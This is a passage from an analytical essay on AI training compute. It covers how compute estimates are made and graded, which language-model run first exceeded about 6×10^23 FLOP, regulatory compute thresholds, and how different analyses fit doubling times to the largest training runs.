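2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve that relates score to training compute.
3. Find the point on each curve that matches the undisclosed model's score, and read off the compute.
4. Take the median of the answers from all the benchmarks.

Developers keep finding ways to get better benchmark scores from the same compute, so old models are a poor basis for estimating a new model's compute. For its 2024 estimates, Epoch AI used only models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest, and found an average error of a factor of 2.2, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high. The smallest Llama 3 model took 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or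 1.2 moles, but the estimate from its benchmark scores was 3.5 × 10^23, or 0.58 mole, which would have wrongly put it below the Avogadro threshold.

Estimates of this kind can't be used as evidence that more compute produces better scores, because calculating them requires assuming that it does. Epoch AI recommends excluding them from any such analysis, and labels each figure in its database by method so that users can do so.

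The method also fails for reasoning models, which generate long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Their scores depend partly on the compute they use while answering, so a high score may not reflect a large training run. This is why OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro have no training compute figure in Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI includes them because of their developers' resources and the strength of the models they probably built on.

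Several other leading models of 2025 do have an estimate in that list, which uses "high-precision" and "low-precision" in place of the two better grades:

| Model | Developer | FLOP | Moles | Precision | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | 760 | High | Hardware, time and company statements |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26 | 250 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
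| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 6.4 × 10^25 | 110 | Low | Benchmark scores |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | 5.2 × 10^25 | 86 | High | Parameters and data |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | 5.0 × 10^25 | 83 | Speculative | Comparison with other models |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.4 × 10^25 | 56 | Low | Remarks about cost |

The Llama 4 Behemoth figure is preliminary, because Meta was still training the model when Epoch AI made the estimate. The figure for Claude Opus 4 depends on several guesses. Epoch AI started with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute it had inferred from benchmark scores. It then assumed that Anthropic had used more compute for Sonnet 4 and more still for the larger Opus 4, and arrived at a range of 83 to 330 moles. Applying the full factor of 31 for a speculative estimate widens the range to about 8 to 7,700 moles. That entire range is above the Avogadro threshold, but it is too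 wide to establish whether Opus 4 or Grok 3 was the larger run.

Grok 4 has the highest public estimate of training compute, and the flagship models of 2026 seem to have no public estimates. Epoch AI's research index, *AI scaling*, lists a September 2026 report that measured how quickly GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 respond to long texts. Anyone with access to a model can time its responses, but estimating its training compute requires information about the hardware, data or cost that the developers have not released.

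## Which run passed the threshold first

Two language models could be called the first to take more than a mole of operations to train. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020 but did not publish it until December 2021. Microsoft and Nvidia trained Megatron-Turing NLG 530B after Gopher but announced it first, in October 2021. Gopher comes first only if runs are ranked by training date and operations that the chips performed twice are counted twice. The usual convention counts them once, which puts Gopher below the threshold and makes Megatron-Turing first by either date.

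### Gopher

*Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) puts Gopher's training compute at 6.31 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.05 moles. On that count, the run passed the threshold in roughly the last two days of its 920 hours.

The figure includes recomputing activations to save memory, which added 33% to the compute. Rae and colleagues included it because they wanted to report the operations the hardware performed, not a theoretical minimum.

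Gopher's published dimensions make it possible to take the repeated work out again. The network has 80 layers, represents each token with 16,384 numbers and reads 2,048 tokens at a time. DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens:

- 80 layers × 12 × 16,384² ≈ 2.58 × 10^11 weights
- 6 × 2.58 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^11 tokens ≈ 4.64 × 10^23 FLOP
- Comparisons between tokens add about 0.10 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 4.74 × 10^23, or 0.79 mole.
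- One extra forward pass adds a third, for a total of about 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.05 moles.

The last line matches the published figure, which is good evidence that the figure counts ordinary training plus one complete repeat of the forward pass. DeepMind's smaller model, with 7.1 billion parameters, needed no recomputation, and its published figure of 1.28 × 10^22 FLOP matches 6ND.

For Gopher, 6ND gives 5.04 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.84 mole. This is slightly more than the layer-by-layer count because Gopher has 280 billion parameters, about 22 billion more than the standard layers account for. Most of the extra parameters probably belong to its method of encoding the distance between tokens, which doesn't have to be recalculated for every token.

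*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), a second DeepMind paper, puts Gopher's training compute at 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.96 mole, which is lower than the first paper's figure. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same budget to train a smaller model, Chinchilla. They attribute the gap between the two figures to a "slightly more accurate calculation" and do not mention recomputation. Their explanation is incomplete, because the layer formula in their appendix, applied to Gopher's dimensions, gives about 4.75 × 10^23 FLOP, well below their own figure.

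*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists a third value, 5.46 × 10^23 FLOP. It equals 6ND with 325 billion tokens instead of the 300 billion DeepMind reported.

| Estimate for Gopher | FLOP | Moles |
|---|---|---|
| Rae and colleagues, with recomputation | 6.31 × 10^23 | 1.05 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 5.76 × 10^23 | 0.96 |
| *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* | 5.46 × 10^23 | 0.91 |
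| 6ND with 300 billion tokens | 5.04 × 10^23 | 0.84 |
| Layer by layer, without recomputation | 4.74 × 10^23 | 0.79 |

Chip time can't settle whether Gopher reached a mole of operations. Gopher was trained on 4,096 of Google's TPU chips, which could have performed 1.67 × 10^24 operations in 920 hours at peak speed. The run would have needed 36% utilization to reach a mole. OpenAI's usual assumption of 33% gives 0.91 mole, but utilization a few percentage points higher would put the run over the threshold.

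Epoch AI allows for an error of up to a factor of 3 in even its most reliable estimates, far more than the gap between Gopher's compute and the threshold. The uncertainty is smaller for Gopher because DeepMind published the size of the network and the amount of data, so the disagreement is mostly about what to count.

### Megatron-Turing NLG 530B

Megatron-Turing is above the threshold on every reasonable count. Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022), in *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, report 530 billion parameters and 270 billion training tokens:

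6 × 5.3 × 10^11 × 2.7 × 10^11 ≈ 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.43 moles

The run would have reached one mole after about 189 billion tokens, 70% of the way through.

The paper also contains enough detail for a check against the hardware. Smith and colleagues timed the system on 280 servers with eight Nvidia A100 chips each. Every chip sustained 1.26 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a batch of 1,920 passages, each 2,048 tokens long, took 60.1 seconds:

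- 2,240 chips × 1.26 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 60.1 seconds ≈ 1.70 × 10^19 FLOP per batch
- 1.70 × 10^19 FLOP ÷ 3.93 million tokens ≈ 4.3 × 10^12 FLOP per token
- 4.3 × 10^12 ÷ 5.3 × 10^11 parameters ≈ 8 FLOP per parameter per token

That is two more than in the 6ND rule, so the measured speed seems to include a repeated forward pass, as Gopher's published total does. With that pass included, Megatron-Turing used about 1.16 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.9 moles. The chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, but only about 30% of peak went into operations that the usual convention counts.

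The figures for the two models are comparable only if both include recomputation or both exclude it. With recomputation, Gopher used 1.05 moles and Megatron-Turing 1.9. Without it, they used 0.79 and 1.43. Megatron-Turing is about 1.8 times as large either way, but comparing its 6ND figure of 1.43 with Gopher's published 1.05 would give a ratio of less than 1.4, because only Gopher's figure includes recomputation.

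### Training date or publication date

It is fairly clear that Gopher was trained first. Megatron-Turing's training text includes a web snapshot from early 2021, so Microsoft and Nvidia can't have started the full run until Gopher's was over. They published first, however, and Rae and colleagues already refer to Megatron-Turing as an announced model.

The date of training is better for studying what laboratories could do, but outsiders learn it late or not at all. DeepMind kept Gopher private for a year, and another company could have trained a larger model in 2020 without ever publishing it. Publication dates suit a forecasting question, which someone has to resolve from public evidence. Both dates are too late for either Metaculus question.

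The delay also affects the list of record runs. In Sevilla and colleagues' dataset, AlphaGo Zero held the record for almost four years, until August 2021. Gopher had used more compute than AlphaGo Zero by the end of 2020, even excluding recomputation. But it never held the public record, because Megatron-Turing was already known when DeepMind published Gopher.

### The near misses

Several other language models of the period came close to a mole. Hoffmann and colleagues list the sizes and training data of the largest, from which 6ND gives:

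| Model | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Moles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.4 × 10^23 | 0.23 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.52 |
| Jurassic-1 | 178 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 0.53 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 | 0.84 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.98 |
| Megatron-Turing | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10^23 | 1.43 |

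Most developers followed GPT-3 and used about 300 billion tokens. With that much text, a model needs about 335 billion parameters to reach a mole of operations, and only Megatron-Turing was that large among the models in the table. Jurassic-1, from the Israeli company AI21 Labs, nearly matched GPT-3 in size and training length, so it was not close. Chinchilla instead used a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times as much text, and came within 2–3% of the threshold.

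LaMDA's position is less certain than the table suggests. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* gives it 674 billion tokens instead of 168 billion, which raises its total to 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, or 0.92 mole. Both totals are below the threshold, but they differ by a factor of four even though LaMDA's developer published a paper about the model.

Two large Chinese models from late 2021 are also candidates. Yuan 1.0, from the server maker Inspur, has about 245 billion parameters and would have needed about 410 billion training tokens to reach a mole. ERNIE 3.0 Titan, from the search company Baidu, has 260 billion parameters and would have needed about 390 billion tokens. Both would have fallen short at the customary 300 billion tokens. A longer run could have put ERNIE 3.0 Titan over the threshold, but Baidu published it in December 2021, too late to be the first publicly known run. It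 could rival Megatron-Turing for first place only if runs are ranked by training date.

Some 2021 models had far more parameters than any of these. Hoffmann and colleagues mention Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.7 trillion, and GLaM, with 1.2 trillion. Both are mixture-of-experts models, so their total parameter counts are not evidence of a one-mole run. Rae and colleagues describe the compute budgets of such models as more modest.

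### Record runs since 2022

Google's PaLM, published in 2022, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, according to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. That is 4.2 moles, or about eight times GPT-3. The later records are far above the Avogadro threshold:

| Model | Developer | Year | FLOP | Moles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing | Microsoft and Nvidia | 2021 | 8.6 × 10^23 | 1.4 |
| PaLM | Google | 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 4.2 |
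| GPT-4 | OpenAI | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 35 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 | 83 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 760 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 830 |

Minerva 540B could also go between PaLM and GPT-4. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) treats it as the largest model of 2022. Google made Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific and mathematical text, so its compute total includes PaLM's. It set a record of its own only if fine-tuning an existing model counts as a new run.

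The order of some later records is uncertain too. Epoch AI based its figure for Gemini 1.0 Ultra partly on benchmark scores, and grades both that figure and GPT-4's "low-precision". The two estimates differ by a factor of 2.4, well within the error, so GPT-4 may have been the larger run. Grok 4's estimate is only 9% above Grok 3's, also well within the error. Grok 3's lead over Gemini 1.0 Ultra is much more certain, because its estimate is nine times as large. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names Grok 3 as the first model in the database above 10^26 FLOP.

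### How many models are above the line

Epoch AI publishes counts of models above 10^23 FLOP, about a sixth of the Avogadro threshold, more often than counts of models above the threshold itself. In April 2024, it listed 81 models above 10^23 FLOP and named another 86 that might qualify but whose developers had disclosed too little to tell. When it announced its data hub, it counted more than 180. By May 2025, it knew of at least 324. The number today must be higher, since new models are still being added to the list and none are removed.

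The number of such models grew slowly at first. The April 2024 survey gives two counts for 2020, 11 in its summary and two in its main text. The lower count fits better, because the survey names only two models from that year, GPT-3 and the chatbot Meena. Developers released 21 in 2022 and 42 in 2023.

The survey includes no game-playing program after AlphaGo Zero. This implies that Epoch AI estimated AlphaStar's training compute at under 10^23 FLOP, less than half of Lyzhov's estimate.

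By mid-2025 there were at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP and 33 known models above 10^25, so the number above 10^24 FLOP, or 1.7 moles, was probably somewhere between the two. The 2024 survey found 38 models above 10^23 FLOP that anyone can download. Of these, 86% were below 10^24, leaving about five above it. The largest was Falcon-180B, at 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP or 6.3 moles.

Kumar and Manning reported about 30 public models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Epoch AI could not confidently say that another 22 were below 10^25.

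These counts all depend on which models are treated as separate. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 as one model in its projections, because the Chinese company DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further. Epoch AI also warns that the projections rely on its list of "notable" models, which misses many smaller ones. Only 156 of the 324 models above 10^23 operations met its criteria for notability.

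### Legal thresholds near 10^23 FLOP

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose under the AI Act if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The compute threshold is only indicative. GPT-3 would meet both conditions. AlphaGo Zero, at 0.57 mole by the later estimate, would meet the first but not the second, because it can only play Go.

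A company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts some openly released models from the first two duties. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", for which the Act sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act and are not binding in themselves, but they still appear to be in use.

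In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 also set a reporting threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but only for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. The threshold for other models was 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above either threshold had to report to the federal government on training plans, the security of their models' weights and the results of safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

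More models pass a fixed threshold every year as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. For a threshold that stays at a tenth of the largest run's compute, their median forecast is 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028.

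## Fitting a growth rate to the largest runs

Analysts usually state the growth of the largest training runs as a doubling time. Published doubling times for the years since 2012 range from 3.4 months to more than two years. The analysts used broadly similar estimates of individual runs and disagreed mainly because they chose different runs and dates.

### From a list of runs to a doubling time

If compute grows by the same factor every year, an ordinary chart of it shoots upwards and is hard to read. A chart of its logarithm is a straight line. The base-10 logarithm of 10^23 is 23 and that of 10^24 is 24, so each step up the chart is a tenfold increase. Fitting a doubling time takes four steps:

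1. Choose the runs, and find the compute and publication date of each.
2. Take the logarithm of each compute figure.
3. Find the straight line with the smallest total squared vertical distance from the points.
4. Convert the slope of the line into a doubling time.

If t is a run's date in years, y is the logarithm of its compute, and t̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the runs, then:

slope = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ Σ(t − t̄)²

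doubling time in months = 12 × log₁₀(2) ÷ slope ≈ 3.6 ÷ slope

A slope of 1 means compute grows tenfold each year, or doubles every 3.6 months. A slope of 0.7 means it grows fivefold each year, or doubles every 5.2 months, and a slope of 0.6 means it grows fourfold each year, or doubles every 6 months.

The term (t − t̄) gives more influence to runs far from the average date. An unusually large run in the middle of the period mostly lifts the whole line, while one at the end makes it steeper and one at the beginning makes it flatter.

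The simplest version uses only two runs. AlexNet came out at the end of September 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in October 2017, with 300,000 times as much compute by OpenAI's count:

- log₂(300,000) ≈ 18.2 doublings
- 60.6 months ÷ 18.2 ≈ 3.3 months per doubling

If the period instead ends in December 2017, when DeepMind published a successor called AlphaZero, it lasts 62 months and the doubling time rises to 3.4 months. An error in the compute estimate for either run also changes the doubling time. If AlphaGo Zero used three times as much compute as OpenAI estimated, the doubling time falls to 3.1 months, and if it used a third as much, the doubling time rises to 3.6 months.

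### OpenAI's 3.4 months

In OpenAI's 2018 analysis, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez fitted their line to 15 systems. They chose relatively well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. They left out important results that used little compute, such as the transformer. The line therefore describes compute-heavy experiments and lies far above the compute used for a typical research paper in 2017.

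OpenAI's post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. AI Impacts preserved that wording, along with a chart caption that gave 3.43 months for the line of best fit. The post now gives 3.4 months, probably to correct the rounding. If the line is extended for five years, a 3.5-month doubling time multiplies compute by about 145,000 and a 3.4-month one by about 205,000. At the 18-month doubling time that the original post used for Moore's law, compute would have grown only 12-fold over the period of the chart.

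OpenAI published compute figures for 12 of the 15 systems, which is enough to repeat most of the fit and to see how much it depends on single runs:

| Runs in the fit | Slope (powers of ten per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 1.10 | 3.3 months |
| Without AlphaGo Zero | 0.98 | 3.7 months |
| Without DQN | 0.99 | 3.7 months |
| Without either | 0.87 | 4.2 months |

DQN, the Atari program, is a strange choice for a chart of large runs, because it came out more than a year after AlexNet and used about a two-hundredth as much compute. It makes the fitted line steeper by pulling it down near the start of the period, and AlphaGo Zero does the same by pulling it up at the end. Removing both lengthens the doubling time by almost a month, but the fitted growth rate is still more than sevenfold a year.

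OpenAI attributed the growth mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Faster chips played a smaller part. Amodei and Hernandez divided the history into four hardware eras:

- Before 2012, researchers rarely used graphics cards for machine learning, which made any of the results on the chart hard to achieve.
- From 2012 to 2014, most runs used one to eight cards, each rated at 1–2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and took 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days.
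- From 2014 to 2016, large runs used 10 to 100 cards rated at 5–10 × 10^12 FLOP/s and took 0.1 to 10 petaflop/s-days. Splitting the training examples among still more cards brought diminishing returns.
- In 2016 and 2017, very large batches, architecture search and self-play let many more chips share a job, and TPUs and faster connections between chips helped too.

Between the second and third eras, the total compute of a typical training run rose about 100-fold, while the speed of a card rose about fivefold. The remaining factor of 20 came from using more cards and running them for longer. Growth from these sources can slow suddenly, because a laboratory that has gone from one card to a thousand can't repeat that thousandfold increase for the same money.

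In 2019, OpenAI added older systems to the analysis, starting with the 1959 perceptron, a simple learning machine. From 1959 to 2012, compute doubled about every two years, roughly in line with Moore's law. At that pace, the 300,000-fold increase would have taken 36 years. OpenAI aimed only for the right order of magnitude in the older estimates, but over such a long period, a tenfold error at one end would change the doubling time only to about 1.8 or 2.3 years. The periods of enthusiasm and disappointment in AI's history, including the "AI winters" when funding fell sharply, are barely visible in the compute figures.

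### The case that growth had stalled

By 2021 the largest runs had clearly fallen below OpenAI's trend line. Alex Lyzhov added seven later models to OpenAI's data and argued that growth had stalled soon after the 2018 post. According to Sevilla and colleagues, he found that GPT-3, the largest run of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have doubled nine times in the 31 months between the two runs, an increase of more than 500-fold.

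Lyzhov was right that the line had failed, but a comparison that starts from AlphaGo Zero exaggerates the slowdown. The largest earlier run for which OpenAI printed a calculation is Google's machine translation system of September 2016, at 79 petaflop/s-days. Using it to divide the period from AlexNet to GPT-3 gives:

- AlexNet to the translation system: 13.7 doublings in 48 months, or 3.5 months each
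- The translation system to GPT-3: 5.5 doublings in 44 months, or 8 months each

By this estimate, growth slowed to less than half its earlier speed but did not stop. The fast early growth doesn't depend on AlphaGo Zero, because the first line doesn't include it. OpenAI's estimate for the translation system is one of its least certain, with a plausible range of 24 to 240 petaflop/s-days. At the low end, the doubling time lengthens from 4.0 to 6.1 months, and at the high end from 3.1 to 11.2 months, so growth slows either way.

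### Three eras and a separate trend

Sevilla and colleagues replied to both analyses in 2022 with a much larger dataset, 123 "milestone" systems from 1952 onwards. To qualify, a system had to learn from data, come with experimental results, advance the state of the art and meet a test of notability, such as more than 1,000 citations, historical importance or notable use in practice. Citations take years to accumulate, so for models from 2020 onwards the team relied on its own judgement.

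They fitted lines to the logarithm of compute, as OpenAI had, but also estimated how far off the growth rate might be, which OpenAI had not. They used the bootstrap, which draws a random sample from the list of systems, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and then fits the line again. They did this 1,000 times, each time also multiplying every compute estimate by a random number between ½ and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates. The confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

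| Period | Systems | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 |
| 2010–2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 |
| Late 2015–2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 |

The rows correspond to the team's Pre Deep Learning Era, Deep Learning Era and Large-Scale Era. The second era has no sharp beginning, but starting it in 2012, the year of AlexNet, instead of 2010 changes the doubling time by only about a tenth of a month.

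The Large-Scale Era is the more original proposal but also the shakier one. Sevilla and colleagues argued that from late 2015, beginning with DeepMind's first AlphaGo, a few companies spent so much on individual projects that these formed a separate trend, well above all other systems, while ordinary systems continued as before. The size of the jump is unclear because the paper gives different figures in different passages, ranging from 10-fold to 1,000-fold.

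To separate the two groups, the team first picked out the large systems by eye, then looked for a rule that reproduced their choice. The rule counts a system as large-scale if the logarithm of its compute is more than 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published around the same time. Lowering the cutoff to 0.54 raises the number of large systems from 20 to 32 but lengthens their doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the result doesn't depend much on the exact cutoff. The result also assumes there are two groups, and the team said they were not confident of that.

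Splitting the data by subject gave similar doubling times for vision (6.0 months) and language (4.8 months), but no usable trend for games. The central estimate for games was 4.5 months, with an interval from −4.1 to 35.5 months, where a negative doubling time means that compute was shrinking. This group includes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, so forecasters had almost no basis for predicting when the next giant game-playing run would arrive.

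### Why the fits disagree

The number of runs made little difference to the estimated doubling time. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to OpenAI's period, from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they had 31 systems, twice as many as OpenAI, and estimated 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. But their interval was 2.8 to 6.2 months, so a forecaster in 2018 who had seen it would have known that growth might be as slow as fourfold a year.

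The choice of period matters more. Fitting all systems from AlexNet to February 2022 gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, while splitting the same data at AlphaZero gives 3.7 months for the first part and 4.5 for the second. Growth over the whole period comes out slower than in either part because the two fitted lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10^21 FLOP at the close of 2017, and the second starts about 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10^19. The AlphaGo programs and a few other large projects raised the end of the first line, and most of the systems published just afterwards were much smaller. A single line fitted to all the data has to span that drop, which makes it less steep.

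AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero have an especially large effect on any fit to the largest runs. In the 2022 dataset, each used at least 20 times as much compute as any earlier system. They raised the growth rate fitted to OpenAI's series because they came at its end, and they lower the rate fitted to the Large-Scale Era because they came near its start. I think this explains much of the apparent contradiction between Amodei and Hernandez, who found very fast growth, and Lyzhov, who found almost none.

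The problem is worst for record runs, because after one enormous run, no later run counts unless it is larger. Sevilla and colleagues had only seven record runs between 2016 and 2022 with both AlphaGo programs included. Their table gives a doubling time of 8.5 months for these, with an interval from 2.3 to 19.3 months, although their text gives a year. Without the two programs, smaller systems counted as records, which raised the number to nine and shortened the doubling time to 7.5 months. The fitted line then explained 93% of the variation instead of 66%. The team cautioned against fitting trends to record runs at all, because outliers are likely to dominate them.

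They considered two ways of reconciling their results with OpenAI's. A single trend may have slowed after 2017, or OpenAI may have combined an ordinary trend with the start of a new, more expensive one. They preferred the second explanation because it fitted the years after 2017 better and because spending on the flagship projects was so much higher than before. They also suggested reasons why growth among the largest models might really have slowed, including the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of coordinating thousands of chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies had not made public.

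The AlphaGo figures have since changed again. Epoch AI's current table of notable models lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the figure in the 2022 dataset. Epoch AI gives no reason in the table, but it has probably stopped counting self-play, because the new figure equals the earlier count of the operations AlphaGo Zero used to learn from its games, excluding those it used to play them. By the new figure, AlphaGo Zero was never a record run, because the same table lists Google's 2016 translation system with ten times as much compute.

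A doubtful entry can also distort the record in the other direction. The table lists FLAN 137B, a Google language model of September 2021, at 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.3 moles, which is probably too high. FLAN is a fine-tuned version of a LaMDA model of the same size, and the table lists LaMDA at 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth as much. If the FLAN figure were right, FLAN would have passed the Avogadro threshold a month before Megatron-Turing. Anyone who fits a line to the records in such a table should check the few runs that set them.

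### Growth of four to five times a year

In 2024, Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates, about three times as many as before, and redefined a frontier model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released. This definition reduces the effect of outliers, because an unusually large run fills only one of the ten places. Under it, training compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year between 2010 and May 2024, compared with 3.7 under the old rule on the same data. Using the top five or top 20 instead of the top ten made little difference.

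A single straight line was a poor description of these models, however. Epoch AI compared it with a line that bends once and with a line that both bends and jumps, using a score that penalizes a formula for being more complicated. Both alternatives beat the straight line in every bootstrap sample. The bend came in or near 2018, and growth was slower after it. How much slower depends again on AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, and on whether the line may jump:

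| AlphaGo Master and Zero | Shape of the line | Recent growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Included | One bend | 3.3 times | 2.8–4.1 | 6.9 months |
| Included | Bend and jump | 4.4 times | 3.7–5.3 | 5.7 months |
| Excluded | One bend | 4.2 times | 3.6–4.9 | 5.8 months |
| Excluded | Bend and jump | 4.8 times | 3.8–6.0 | 5.3 months |

Epoch AI preferred the third row, arguing that the AlphaGo programs are unusual in machine learning because most of their compute went into simulating games. Excluding them for that reason is reasonable when fitting a trend in language models, but it would have been hard to defend in 2018, when self-play looked like a leading candidate for the next giant run.

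Epoch AI offered a tentative explanation for the bend. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the computing power available, so once researchers saw that larger networks worked better, they could scale up quickly on existing hardware. Runs beyond about 10^22 FLOP needed large purpose-built clusters, so scaling up took longer. This fits OpenAI's account that the gains up to 2017 came mainly from putting more chips on each job.

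Training compute for language models alone grew much faster, by a factor of 9.5 a year from June 2017 to May 2024. Epoch AI interpreted this as catching up. Language models started far below the game-playing and vision systems and reached the frontier around the time of GPT-3, and their growth then slowed to about five times a year. A forecaster who fitted a growth rate only to language models from before 2020 would have mistaken their rise to the frontier for growth of the frontier.

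Individual companies followed a similar path. The largest models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind grew about fivefold a year and those from Meta about sevenfold, with wide intervals. The best summary of all these fits, in Epoch AI's view, was four to five times a year. As a check, it started from GPT-3 and projected forwards at both rates:

| Model | Projection at 4 times a year | Projection at 5 times a year | Estimated compute |
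|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra (December 2023) | 4 × 10^25 | 8 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 |

With OpenAI's doubling time of 3.4 months, the same starting point would have led to about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for GPT-4, more than ten times too high. However, the data behind the range of four to five times a year include GPT-4 and Gemini, which weakens the check. With only the data available before GPT-3, Epoch AI would have found growth of 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 times a year for frontier models. Those rates put GPT-4 between 8 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate of GPT-4's compute is well inside that range, but the two projections differ by nearly a factor of ten after less than three years.

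The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, is that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four to six times), doubling every 5.2 months. This estimate uses the five largest language models at each date, whose compute has grown about 10,000-fold. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the largest run grew about 1,600-fold, or 4.2 times a year. The top-five series grew faster because it starts from a much lower level. Of the language models before GPT-3 in Epoch AI's table, only Meena used more than about a tenth of GPT-3's compute.

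These recent rates rest on much weaker data than the older ones. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, but it graded only nine of their compute estimates "high-precision". If the Grok 4 estimate were off by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, growth since GPT-3 could be anywhere from 3.4 to 5.2 times a year.

### GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

A new flagship model can use less compute than the last one even when the trend in the largest runs is upward. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, notes that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, and that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, which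 OpenAI had released earlier the same year. GPT-4.5 used perhaps 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP.

The reason is how OpenAI divided compute between pretraining and post-training. Most of a language model's training compute goes into pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Post-training, which shapes how it answers, had typically used about a hundredth as much. In 2024, researchers made post-training much more productive by having models practise long chains of reasoning. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could match a model's earlier performance with about a tenth of the pretraining, but stresses that the figure is rough and varies between benchmarks.

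OpenAI could therefore get a better model from a smaller run. In principle, it could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have required more experiments, more specialised training data and more time than OpenAI had while competitors were releasing strong models. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, counting experiments as well as the final run.

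A line fitted to the largest runs is a poor guide to the compute behind the best model on the market. The largest runs kept growing at about five times a year, but in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times GPT-4's compute. Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times as much as GPT-4 without clearly beating its competitors.

Epoch AI expected the pause to be temporary. One estimate had post-training compute growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at a hundredth of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and further growth would then raise the total substantially. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to need more compute than GPT-4.5, but there is no public compute figure for a 2026 flagship model that could confirm this. The definition of training compute may also become harder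 to apply. If a large model generates the training text for a smaller one, it is debatable whether the smaller model's total should include some of the larger model's compute.

### The 2018 line extended to 2025

Grok 4, released in mid-2025, is the largest known run and so the natural test of OpenAI's line. Continuing the line from AlphaGo Zero gives:

- October 2017 to July 2025: 93 months ÷ 3.4 ≈ 27 doublings
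- 2^27 ≈ 130 million
- 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP × 130 million ≈ 2 × 10^31 FLOP

The estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the line is about 40,000 times too high. It reached Grok 4's level in early 2021, less than a year after GPT-3.

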